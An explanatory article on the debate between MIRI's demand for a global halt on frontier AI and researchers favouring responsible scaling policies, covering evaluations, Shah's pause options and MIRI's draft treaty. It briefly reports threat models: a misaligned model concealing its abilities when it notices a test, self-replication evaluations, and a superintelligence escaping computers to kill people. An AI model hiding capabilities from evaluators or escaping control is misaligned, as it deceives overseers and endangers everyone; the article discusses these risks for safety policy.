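# Halting frontier AI or scaling it under conditions: the dispute among AI safety researchers

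## The two camps and what they agree on

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, researchers who study how such models could cause a catastrophe have disagreed over whether anyone should keep making them more capable. Some want an enforced worldwide halt, with no fixed end date, to work towards superintelligence (AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American nonprofit, leads this camp. Others would let development continue on the condition that models are tested for dangerous abilities, safeguards match those abilities, and development stops if the safeguards fall short. These conditional-scaling researchers share much of MIRI's fear, and several work for, or have close ties to, the companies that build the models.

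### How developers build a frontier model, and why the end point frightens people

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and an automatic procedure, not the developers, sets their final values. The network reads enormous amounts of text and predicts each next word or word fragment, while the procedure shifts every weight slightly towards a better prediction. After weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, the model has broad abilities. Further training, called fine-tuning, teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Anyone who copies the file of weights has the model, so protection against theft is a major part of safety plans.

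Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. More compute has generally meant more capable models, and developers call increasing capability "scaling". They can also use better methods, known as algorithmic progress, to get the same capability with less compute, or improve a finished model with better fine-tuning, tools or prompting.

Developers don't write a model's abilities or aims by hand, and nobody can reliably predict from its weights what it will do in a situation they did not test. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. The whole dispute stems from disagreement over whether alignment can succeed in time for superintelligence.

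Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave the pessimistic answer its widest audience in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, published in TIME in March 2023. He argued that developers do not know how to make a system care about human beings. A system that doesn't care about people could kill them without hating them, since they are made of matter it could use for something else. He expects humanity to lose completely in a conflict with a much more intelligent opponent, as the eleventh century would lose to the twenty-first. He also argued that such a system would not stay confined to computers for long, because laboratories already make proteins to order from DNA sequences that customers email to them.

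The argument for stopping early also relies heavily on two further claims. One is that engineers normally learn from their failures, but the first serious failure here would leave nobody alive to learn from it. The other is that the critical thresholds may not be visible, so a laboratory could cross one without noticing. Yudkowsky guessed that making superhuman intelligence safe could easily take thirty years, about half the time the field had needed to reach the capabilities of 2023. He concluded that the expected result is that everyone dies. Conditional-scaling researchers accept much of this reasoning but not the near-certainty, and they are more confident that danger can be detected before it arrives.

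### Evaluations and responsible scaling policies

That trust rests on capability evaluations. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at the AI company Anthropic, defined a capability evaluation as a test of whether a model could do a task if it were trying to. One such task is copying itself to other machines and keeping itself running there. Testers may first fine-tune the model on such tasks, so that a habit of refusing does not hide an ability. Hubinger contrasted this with a safety evaluation, which tests whether a model would actually try. He thought careful engineers could make capability evaluations reliable, but wrote that nobody yet knew how to do safety evaluations robustly.

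The two tests cover different stages. While models are weak, a developer can argue that a model is safe because it cannot do serious harm. Once a model could plausibly seize control from people, that argument no longer holds, and the developer needs evidence about what the model would do. Hubinger hoped that researchers would by then understand models' inner workings well enough to provide that evidence. If they did not, his scheme would block further scaling until they did.

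A responsible scaling policy (RSP) turns such tests into a published rule. According to Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, first suggested the idea. The standard definition comes from *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published by METR when it was still ARC's evaluation team, called ARC Evals. In an RSP, a developer states what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions deploying or scaling further would be too dangerous until those protections improve. METR wanted a good policy to cover the observations that would signal danger, the protections needed, the testing procedure, the response if protections lag behind, and a way for outsiders to check that the developer follows the policy.

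METR gives the example of a model that could walk an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Its developer would need safeguards that keep users from getting such help, and security strong enough to keep thieves from the model's weights. Without the safeguards, the developer should not deploy the model, even internally. If its security is too weak, it should protect the weights as well as it can and build no more models of that kind until its security improves. For more extreme abilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, METR thought a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

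Anthropic (2023) put the first such policy from a major AI company into effect on 19 September 2023. The policy's structure is based on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed its model of the time, Claude 2, at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). Models at this level show early signs of dangerous abilities but do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe, by which the company meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeds at half of a set of tasks that test for early signs of autonomous replication. Anthropic promised that before training such a model, it would have security that non-state attackers would be unlikely to defeat and that even states could defeat only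 at significant expense. It also promised not to deploy the model unless experts had tried hard to extract catastrophic help from it and failed.

The central promise was a conditional pause, which begins only when a model reaches a stated danger level without adequate safeguards. To avoid overshooting that level, Anthropic set a safety margin measured in "effective compute", roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvements in method. It aimed for its tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger, and it committed to testing every three months and after every fourfold increase. In the worst case, a model passes the trigger point just after a test. Its effective compute can then grow at most fourfold before the next test, which leaves a 1.5-fold margin for growth during testing.

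The arithmetic does not protect anyone if the tests fail to detect the ability. Anthropic conceded that it had no way to establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and that a misaligned model at ASL-4 might notice a test and conceal its abilities. It had not yet defined ASL-4 but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model, an approach it compared to building an aeroplane while flying it.

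If a test did trigger without the safeguards in place, Anthropic was to pause training and investigate. It could then resume after showing that the test had been too cautious, or wait until the safeguards existed. If the model had already passed the danger level, the company was to lock away the weights and consider deleting them. It reserved one exception, for an emergency in which, say, a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent; in that case it might loosen its restrictions in consultation with governments. (Anthropic has since changed the policy, including the promise to pause.)

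METR suggested a similar exception for developers in general, provided that any developer using it openly admitted that its scaling was no longer safe. METR also wrote that voluntary commitments would not be enough and that it did not intend them to replace regulation.

### How MIRI came to ask for a halt

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. According to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024), Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong once he looked into the alignment problem, and the institute turned to that problem around 2003. It later spent years building a community of people concerned with existential risk, then began foundational research on alignment in 2013 and a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017. In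 December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed".

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. Until recently it had thought a binding international agreement so hard to get that a technical solution was more promising, despite the lack of progress. It reversed that view because of events in 2023. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, which left less time for alignment research. The public and policymakers also took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Stewart (2024), in *April 2024 Newsletter*, reported that Yudkowsky's article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing. Later that year Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, attended a Senate forum that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer,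 opened by asking all attendees for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

In the TIME article, Yudkowsky had already made the demand that MIRI would later adopt. He was answering an open letter that called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He declined to sign it because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and a ceiling on training compute that would fall as algorithms improved. He thought states should be willing to enforce the moratorium with air strikes on a rogue data centre or other uses of force, though he did not expect any of this to happen.

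In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would probably prioritize policy and communications over research. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity's understanding had changed drastically and developers could keep such systems out of malicious or careless hands. It thought this plan was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other it knew of. Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, dissented in a footnote. She thought MIRI's medium-term advantage lay in research, and she expected more from persuading decision-makers at the AI companies than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

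In a second statement, its *2024 Communications Strategy*, published in May, MIRI (2024) said its objective was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It said it was being blunt on purpose, because it feared that the usual trading of concessions among legislators would make any law on extinction risk useless. It also made a smaller request, that governments and companies build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop later if they decide to. It repeated that never building superintelligence would be a tragedy, so even MIRI sees the halt as a very long postponement.

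As part of that strategy, Yudkowsky and Soares published a short book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025. It argues that if any group anywhere builds superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, everyone on Earth will die. Yudkowsky had written nearly the same sentence in a note he added to his TIME article in 2023. If this is right, no country or company can win a race to superintelligence, and a stop that leaves even one capable developer free to continue does not remove the danger. MIRI has since written its demand as a draft treaty.

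### The researchers on the other side

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, did more than anyone to design RSPs, and METR credits him with much of their intellectual content. Holden Karnofsky helped METR with the framing while he was at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, and had spent months trying to get such policies adopted. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, has compared the kinds of stop and prefers a conditional one. Hubinger helped draft Anthropic's policy and was a research fellow at MIRI for three years before joining the company.

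Karnofsky opened *We're Not Ready* (2023) by disclosing that he is married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. A reader asked in the comments how far these ties explained his preference for RSPs over an immediate pause. The question is fair, and the essay can't settle it. But some of the essay's statements are at odds with the interests of an AI company, starting with his view of what the world should do.

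### An ideal pause, and the one on offer

"If it were all up to me, the world would pause now," Karnofsky wrote in October 2023. If the world shared his estimate of the risks, regulation would stop general improvement of AI beyond the state of the art everywhere. It would also cover the most useful chips and any algorithmic advances that contributed significantly to such improvement. Work on narrow applications could continue. The pause would end when it was clear how to take a further step with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would resume before any later step for which that was not clear. He found it plausible that this cycle should last for decades.

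His reasons overlap heavily with MIRI's. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built advanced AI soon and on the current path. He thought it hard to rule out that a modest step up from the models of 2023 would be catastrophically dangerous. He also doubted that security or alignment research would be ready, and thought even decades might not be enough. A month earlier, Rob Bensinger of MIRI had argued for a long pause on much the same ground in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), saying that the world is technically unprepared and will have little time to catch up once smarter-than-human AI exists.

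Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, came to a similar view with more reservations. He wrote that in an ideal world the safest course would be to pause immediately until developers were better prepared. He thought a global, lasting and well-enforced pause that also covered some computing hardware would cut the risk significantly further than RSPs could, but would have major drawbacks. He also thought the risk at the time was low enough that a company with a good plan for detecting danger could defend continuing development. He guessed that very good RSPs, properly carried out, might reduce the risk tenfold, and clarified in the comments that this figure assumed international regulation. Even with that reduction, he thought it reasonable to object that a 1% chance of private companies causing extinction is not "responsible".

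METR edited its page that same month, after readers worried that it seemed to present conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause that the world could achieve globally and reliably. Hubinger did not go as far as the other two. He sympathised with people who wanted a permanent stop but called it not yet realistic. He suggested that the best way to get one was still through RSPs, with thresholds that no developer could meet.

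So the two camps disagree mostly about what to seek in the actual world, though some disagreement would remain even in the ideal one. Christiano expects that stronger signs of dangerous capabilities will probably appear before a catastrophe, while Yudkowsky thinks a laboratory might see none. Karnofsky would lift a pause in small steps as the science improved, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares, according to MIRI, believe that people should find ways to enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment at all.

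The main objections to campaigning for a halt concern what such a campaign would produce in practice. Karnofsky feared a "partial pause", one that leaves out some countries, some developers, or some sources of progress such as chips and algorithms. Both he and Christiano raised versions of three objections:

- A halt cannot win enough political support, because too many people doubt the danger or put other aims first, and that is unlikely to change without much clearer evidence.
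- Progress would rebound when the stop ended, because chips and methods that had piled up in the meantime (an "overhang") would let developers advance faster than if they had never stopped.
- Less careful developers would gain, because work would move to countries with laxer rules and the people most worried about the risks would be the ones who stopped.

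## What kinds of stop are being proposed

Campaigners, researchers and legislators use the word "pause" for very different plans, and an objection to one plan may not apply to another. The plans differ in whom they bind, what they restrict, what starts the stop and what ends it. If a stop binds only American companies, work can move abroad. If it restricts training runs but not chips or algorithms, those keep improving during the stop. If it ends on a set date, developers can resume even if nothing has become safer.

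### The six-month letter of 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute open letter that Yudkowsky declined to sign, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its more than 31,000 signatories asked the laboratories to stop voluntarily, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium only if the laboratories did not act quickly. The pause covered only large training runs. The signatories said they did not mean a pause on AI development in general, and they did not ask chipmakers to stop making chips or researchers to stop improving algorithms. They wanted the pause to begin at once, without waiting for a test result or an accident.

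The letter is vaguest about when the pause should end. The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend "at least 6 months" writing shared safety protocols, strict enough that any system following them would be safe beyond a reasonable doubt. But they did not ask for training to stay suspended until those protocols existed, so the only definite condition for ending the pause was that six months had passed. They also set the limit by how powerful a system is, which nobody can measure before training it. Later proposals mostly use training compute instead, which a regulator can check in advance.

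### Shah's five options

In September 2023 Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind compared five policies. He asked how good each would be if its supporters got it adopted, leaving aside whether they could. His end point was artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at a human level across all cognitive tasks.

| Option | What happens | Shah's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Developers scale up as fast as they can, and test for safety only where it doesn't slow them down | Bad, because it would drastically raise the risk of an existential catastrophe |
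| Iterative deployment | Developers release systems, watch for harms, design remedies, and can withdraw a release | Better than full speed |
| Conditional pause | Regulators stop development when a model reaches a set level of risk on standard tests, until its developer shows that the harm will not arise | Much better than iterative deployment |
| Unconditional temporary pause | Regulators ban models above a compute limit and lower the limit over time | Clearly worse than a conditional pause, and possibly worse than iterative deployment |
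| Unconditional permanent pause | Governments ban all progress towards AGI, including better algorithms and chips | Tentatively the best of the five in some forms, but unrealistic |

Iterative deployment is how societies handle most new technologies. Shah thought it better than developing AI at full speed because people could notice a risk and deal with it before it threatened everyone. A conditional pause adds a point at which development must stop, set with some room for error. In his example, regulators test whether a model can copy itself and survive without human help, and its developer must pause once the model can do 80% of the component tasks with 80% reliability. He took two objections seriously, that progress would speed up after the pause and that less cautious developers would catch up, but he thought both were less bad than carrying on with a model that might plausibly be very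 dangerous.

The 2023 letter called for an unconditional temporary pause. Shah assumed that the minimum resources needed to destroy the world fall by half an order of magnitude, or about threefold, every year. Under that assumption, a compute limit would have to fall at the same rate to give the same protection, and would be 100,000 times lower after ten years. Eventually, either governments replace the pause with some other system of rules, or the limit becomes so low that somebody breaks the law and builds AGI. Shah also disliked how early such a pause begins, because it would leave safety researchers only weaker models to study.

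Shah's view of a permanent ban depended on what it restricts. He did not favour a version in which governments limit only large training runs, then resort to extreme surveillance once even a very small amount of compute is dangerous. The versions he ranked highest also stop work on new architectures, training methods and chips, so the dangerous amount should fall much more slowly, if at all. In one of them, a tightly monitored government project keeps trying to build AGI safely. Another writer objected that an indefinite pause would require a global police state. Shah agreed that it eventually would if research and hardware kept improving, but said that banning those improvements seemed much easier than building a police state.

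He ranked the ban highly for two reasons. A world able to enforce it could probably solve many of its other problems too, which makes AGI less urgent. People could also develop many of AGI's benefits with their own intelligence, though later. He then set the ban aside because he believed nearly everyone agreed it was not realistically available. He therefore argues for a conditional pause only as the best of the remaining options, so someone who thinks a full ban is achievable could accept his whole ranking and still campaign for the ban.

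Some offers to stop depend on what rivals do rather than on what tests show a model can do. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit, according to *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (2026) by the British peer Lord Hunt.

### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a halt covering training, chips and algorithms would involve. Its four authors, all from MIRI's technical governance team, drafted a treaty of fifteen articles and borrowed many provisions from arms control. They describe their numbers as best guesses that would need further study.

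The United States and China would lead the coalition, because most frontier development happens there. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. The plan is for nearly every other country to join. Members could keep making and using AI chips under supervision, while countries outside the coalition would face an embargo on the chips and the equipment for making them.

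The rules for training depend on compute:

- Above 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros), nobody in a member country may train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance, open its code and data to review, and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both give written permission. The technical body can examine the model during training and order a pause.
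- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without asking.

A lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models. Many of these models have public weights, so governments cannot stop people from running them, but they can prevent large modifications. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles.

These limits are lower than the one in the 2023 letter, which would have let any laboratory match GPT-4. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and about 30 models had passed that mark by 2025. The ceiling is therefore less than a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The gap in ability is much smaller because methods have improved. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that the authors considered close to the state of the art in August 2025, took only three times the permitted maximum. The authors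 would rather have limited what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they limited compute instead.

Training on this scale needs specialised chips, which are easier to count than software. Members would have 120 days to move every sizeable group of AI chips into declared, monitored sites. Outside those sites, no group of chips could exceed the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own a cluster of that size. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely.

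The authors set the chip limit at 16 to fit the limits on training. An H100 can perform roughly 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, and a training run might use half of that in practice, so 16 chips manage about 1.6 × 10^16. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore do a small run of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years for a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP.

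Finding all the chips would be harder than counting them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate sites with around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. To find small clusters, governments would have to rely on sales records, compulsory reporting and informants. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them.

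Inspectors would also have to check what the chips in declared sites are doing. With 2025 algorithms, chips training a model must exchange data much faster than chips running a finished one, so inspectors could allow only slow connections between them. People could then keep using existing models, but large training runs would be impractical. If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. The scheme assumes that running existing models is fairly harmless. The authors thought this was true of the models of August 2025, which did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence, but they warned that monitoring would become harder, and might become impossible, as models improved.

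The agreement also restricts research, because better methods and chips would otherwise undo the limits on compute. The restrictions cover work on more efficient ways to train general-purpose models, training spread over many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Work on a particular application, such as drug discovery, could continue if it did not advance general abilities. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 research staff, few enough to monitor. They concede that a few people working on a new kind of AI with ordinary computers would be much harder to detect.

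### Inspection and the use of force

A member that suspected another of cheating could request a "challenge inspection". The suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's decision, and would face at most 20 such visits a year. But the Council can order an inspection only by consensus, so the United States or China could veto a visit to its own territory. This gap is serious because those two countries are the most able to run a secret project. To compensate, the draft provides for each of them to check on the other with its own intelligence services, and for asylum for people who report violations.

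Members could respond to an attempt to build superintelligence with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb the facilities involved, whether or not the host country had joined. A country that used force would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and why, limit harm to civilians where practical, and stop once the threat was gone. It could not use the attack to change a government or take territory. The other members would agree not to treat a justified strike as aggression. The authors cite as precedents the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Both targeted large fixed installations, and a group of a few hundred chips would be much harder to find.

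The authors accept that the world would give up useful AI abilities, that the United States would lose its lead, that inspections might leak secrets, and that governments could abuse their new powers. They argue that the risk of abuse is worse on the current path, because it may leave control of superintelligence to between one and ten people.

### How the halt would begin and end

The agreement requires only enough political will to take effect, not a prior danger sign. Scher and colleagues say that this will does not yet exist, so they sketch a gradual approach. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration on acceptable uses of AI and start tracking chips in their own countries. They would then set up secure lines of communication, exchange confidential information about their most important systems every year, and warn each other of large training runs. Negotiations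 on binding limits and trials of the inspection methods would follow before the full agreement came into force. MIRI's governance research agenda also separates building an "Off Switch", the means to restrict dangerous AI internationally, from the halt itself, which would come later.

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest what might justify lifting it: a strong alignment field that has been solving problems for years, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, firm controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. World leaders might also want answers to unemployment and concentrated power. More than 130,000 people have signed a short 2025 statement, published by the Future of Life Institute, that has only two conditions. They want governments to ban the development of superintelligence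 until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

Neither list specifies how much agreement among scientists would count as consensus. MIRI's articles themselves contain no test for lifting the halt. In practice, the halt would end when the United States and China agreed to amend the text or raise the limits, and either could refuse indefinitely. A country could also withdraw, but it would have to give a year's notice, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and remain open to attack if it then tried to build superintelligence. MIRI admits that such barriers can fail, as they did when North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and later tested a bomb.

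### What MIRI wants the time for

The authors think a stop of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they want the world to prepare for one that could last decades. During the stop, governments would direct effort towards alignment and the social and political problems that superintelligence would bring. Their plan ends with building superintelligence safely.

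Nate Soares had put much less hope in alignment research two years earlier. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, which reviewed AI companies' safety policies just before the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, he saw only a "faint hope" that alignment would prove manageable in the coming decades. His priorities for governments included limiting compute, monitoring chips, and halting the development of better ones indefinitely. He left out alignment research outside the companies because he doubted that companies or regulators could tell whether it was making progress.

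He recommended that governments and researchers invest in other routes to greater intelligence, such as whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer) and cognitive augmentation (making living people more intelligent). Either would be at least as radical as a language model, so he is not rejecting advanced technology in general. He prefers these routes because they start from human minds, which already have human values. Shah made a related point in favour of a permanent ban, that human enhancement and brain emulation could sustain technological progress without AGI.

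If this preference means the halt has to continue until people have become much more intelligent, its length depends on progress in biology and neuroscience, which nobody can reliably predict. The preference also conflicts somewhat with the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which leaves room to restrict connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, if it seems likely to lead to superintelligence. Whole-brain emulation would need such maps.

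### Stops by one country

MIRI asks for nearly everything at once in its plan, but campaigners may get much less. Holden Karnofsky considered two possible results in *We're Not Ready*, both partial pauses.

In one scenario Karnofsky considered, the US Congress bans training runs larger than those that produced the best existing models. The public broadly supports the law, though not overwhelmingly, and it is implicitly meant to last until there is a convincing scientific way to put limits on the risk. Karnofsky thought this would probably be good, even if other countries showed no sign of following, enforcement at home began weakly, and the law did nothing about chips, algorithms or improvements to finished models. He expected the law to signal to the world how serious the danger was, and hoped that international action and better enforcement would follow.

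In the other scenario, a president restricts scaling by executive order. The next president from the other party will probably cancel the order, enforcement is patchy, and chips and algorithms keep improving. Karnofsky thought this would be bad. He called both judgements guesses, and had "very low confidence" in the favourable one.

Each case binds a single country, has weak enforcement at first, and does not restrict chips or algorithms. They differ mainly in how much support the stop has and what is likely to end it. The law is supposed to last until the science improves, while the order lasts until power changes hands. Developers could then use everything that had built up in the meantime without being any better prepared. Karnofsky judged a partial pause mostly by whether it could last long enough to be useful and grow into something broader, so he did not object to all of them.

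A bill now before the US Congress combines two kinds of stop. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented it in September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It would ban superintelligence permanently and require developers of the most advanced systems to pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy such systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. As a law with no built-in expiry, it resembles Karnofsky's better case. But the pause would end when officials finished writing the rules, which may happen well before anyone knows how to limit the risk. The bill is also unlikely to pass in a Congress with a Republican majority.

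Other campaigners want to ban only superintelligence. Andrea Miotti argues for this on behalf of the nonprofit ControlAI in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (2026). He rejects "pacing", or slowing development without stopping it, because developing superintelligence more slowly would lead to the same outcome. He also describes a British bill that the member of parliament Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence domestically and oblige the government to seek an international ban.

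A narrow ban like this should meet less resistance from people who use or sell today's AI. But officials would need to know how close to superintelligence a developer may come, and nobody can say in advance which training run would cross the line. The Sanders–Casar bill's definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, and a regulator who waited to observe that ability would be too late. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence almost the same way, but add a rule that can be enforced beforehand, which requires members to treat any unauthorised development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build it.

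## Whether a lasting halt can be won politically

MIRI's draft agreement cannot take effect without the United States and China, and neither government has shown any wish to stop. Conditional-scaling researchers treat this as a reason to campaign for something else. Their objection has three premises:

- A worldwide halt needs agreement among governments that do not share the fear behind it.
- Those governments will not agree until they see much clearer evidence of danger.
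- In the meantime, people who worry about AI achieve more by backing measures that a wider group will accept.

Paul Christiano accepted all three in 2023. He wrote that the world was not united around reducing the risk of global catastrophe, and that a worldwide pause seemed unlikely "without much clearer evidence of serious risk". In the discussion under his essay, he said he himself would vote for a lower danger threshold than Anthropic's, or for stricter protections on any system bigger than LLaMA, a language model Meta had released that year. But he added that he was not the median voter, so he would say his piece and then try to convince people or find a workable compromise.

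Christiano expected RSPs to supply some of the missing evidence. If leading developers tested their models, found serious danger and stopped, governments could use the test results and years of experience with the halted systems. He thought that even very good RSPs, backed by international regulation, would require significantly less political will than an immediate global moratorium. He called this debatable, and admitted he did not know whether a conditional pause would be feasible even with that evidence.

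Holden Karnofsky saw responsible scaling policies (RSPs) as a good compromise with people whose views differed from his. Rohin Shah explained why the compromise might appeal to them. Most people agree that nobody should build a very dangerous AI system, so they disagree only about where to draw the line. The more clearly the line is tied to harm, the fewer people object to it. A conditional pause also doesn't require anyone to give up anything they already do. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary can agree to it, expecting that no model will ever reach the line.

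One small survey suggests that specialists widely agree on this principle. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites the answers of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought that AGI laboratories "should pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". The statement leaves "sufficiently" undefined, so people who would draw the line in very different places can all agree with it, but they will disagree when a regulator has to set a numerical threshold.

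Shah thought an unconditional pause was not very achievable, but he wasn't confident of that and said it was not a crux for him. He thought a conditional pause was the better policy even if a temporary ban could pass. He was also fairly optimistic that governments could enforce significant regulation if they had the will.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the objection much more strongly in 2025. He said he was not at all an advocate of stopping or pausing AI, because "it's just not possible". He argued that America's adversaries would keep building it and that he already had "many trillions of dollars of capital lined up against" him.

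If that is right, it also counts against conditional pauses. A conditional pause would stop developers when their models were more capable and more valuable than today's, and the same rivals and investors would want them to continue. Anthropic's own plans assumed that a stop was possible. In March 2023 it wrote that if AI safety proved unsolvable, its role would be to sound the alarm so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. Christiano avoids this difficulty because he expects evidence to change what governments and companies will accept. So the disagreement with MIRI is partly about whether that evidence will come in time and partly about what people should say before it does.

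### MIRI's replies

David Manheim favoured a negotiated global regime but said he could not yet support any concrete pause proposal, complaining that the proposals lacked clear criteria, reliable monitoring and "buy-in" from the parties whose cooperation they needed. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that missing buy-in was not a reason to withhold support. If everyone waits until many others have publicly backed a policy, he argued, good ideas never gain their first supporters, and the range of respectable positions (the "Overton window") stays where it is. He advised people to state what they believe and rank the options, including excellent but unrealistic ones, so that they could then discuss feasibility and compromise knowing one another's real views.

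Bensinger also thought that any policy capable of preventing human extinction would have to be extreme and new, so people who consider only what is plainly feasible today would rule out everything that might work. He would still have welcomed a voluntary moratorium by the companies as a smaller step, because even six months would allow more time to persuade governments, and one pause might make a more ambitious one easier to imagine.

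This is a good answer to someone whose only objection is that nobody else supports a halt. It does less to answer Manheim's complaints about criteria and monitoring, which MIRI tried to address two years later with its draft treaty. It also works only if there is hidden support for a halt. If most officials have considered the danger and don't believe in it, more candour from people who do may change little.

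A commenter argued that support would also be hard to keep once a pause had begun. Governments would need a lot of new evidence to do anything stronger after a temporary pause expired, but the pause would have slowed the progress that produces such evidence. An indefinite halt would not require a second decision, but voters and leaders would have to keep making sacrifices for it through years in which nothing frightening happened.

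In the same discussion, Bensinger cited as precedents the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed to restrict their own experiments with recombinant DNA, and countries that have banned dangerous but profitable inventions without pursuing them in secret. A critic asked whether anyone in the last 150 years had successfully paused a technology even 1% as useful as a nuclear weapon. Another reader gave the example of vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. A published estimate put their value at between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, more than the three big AI laboratories were worth at the time. The critic answered that a vaccine company cannot collect most of that value, and that a country that skips such trials does not put itself at a rival's mercy.

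The critic's distinction seems right, and it weakens most of the precedents. The money at stake has also grown enormously. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), roughly 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI. A halt would therefore hurt many people outside AI companies, including anyone with a pension invested in shares.

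Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They believe both would be willing if their leaders understood the risk. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough, since governments already strictly regulate dangers hundreds of times less likely, for instance in the nuclear industry. They also think people who don't fear misaligned AI can still support a halt, because it would reduce the risk of mass unemployment, misuse and conflict between states.

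This is MIRI's version of a coalition argument. In 2023, Shah agreed that many communities wanted to stop large technology companies from scaling unsafe AI, but he expected them to ask for quite different remedies from the ones alignment calls for.

Some of the evidence that Scher and colleagues cite also suggests that understanding the danger is not enough to make people stop. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10–25%. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation's existence, and has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would happen without him. Both men kept building AI, and the MIRI team calls this a collective action problem, in which each developer would need to know that the others were stopping too. Government leaders could become just as frightened and still reason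 the same way. The treaty's inspections are meant to give them that assurance, but governments would have to want the treaty before the inspections could begin.

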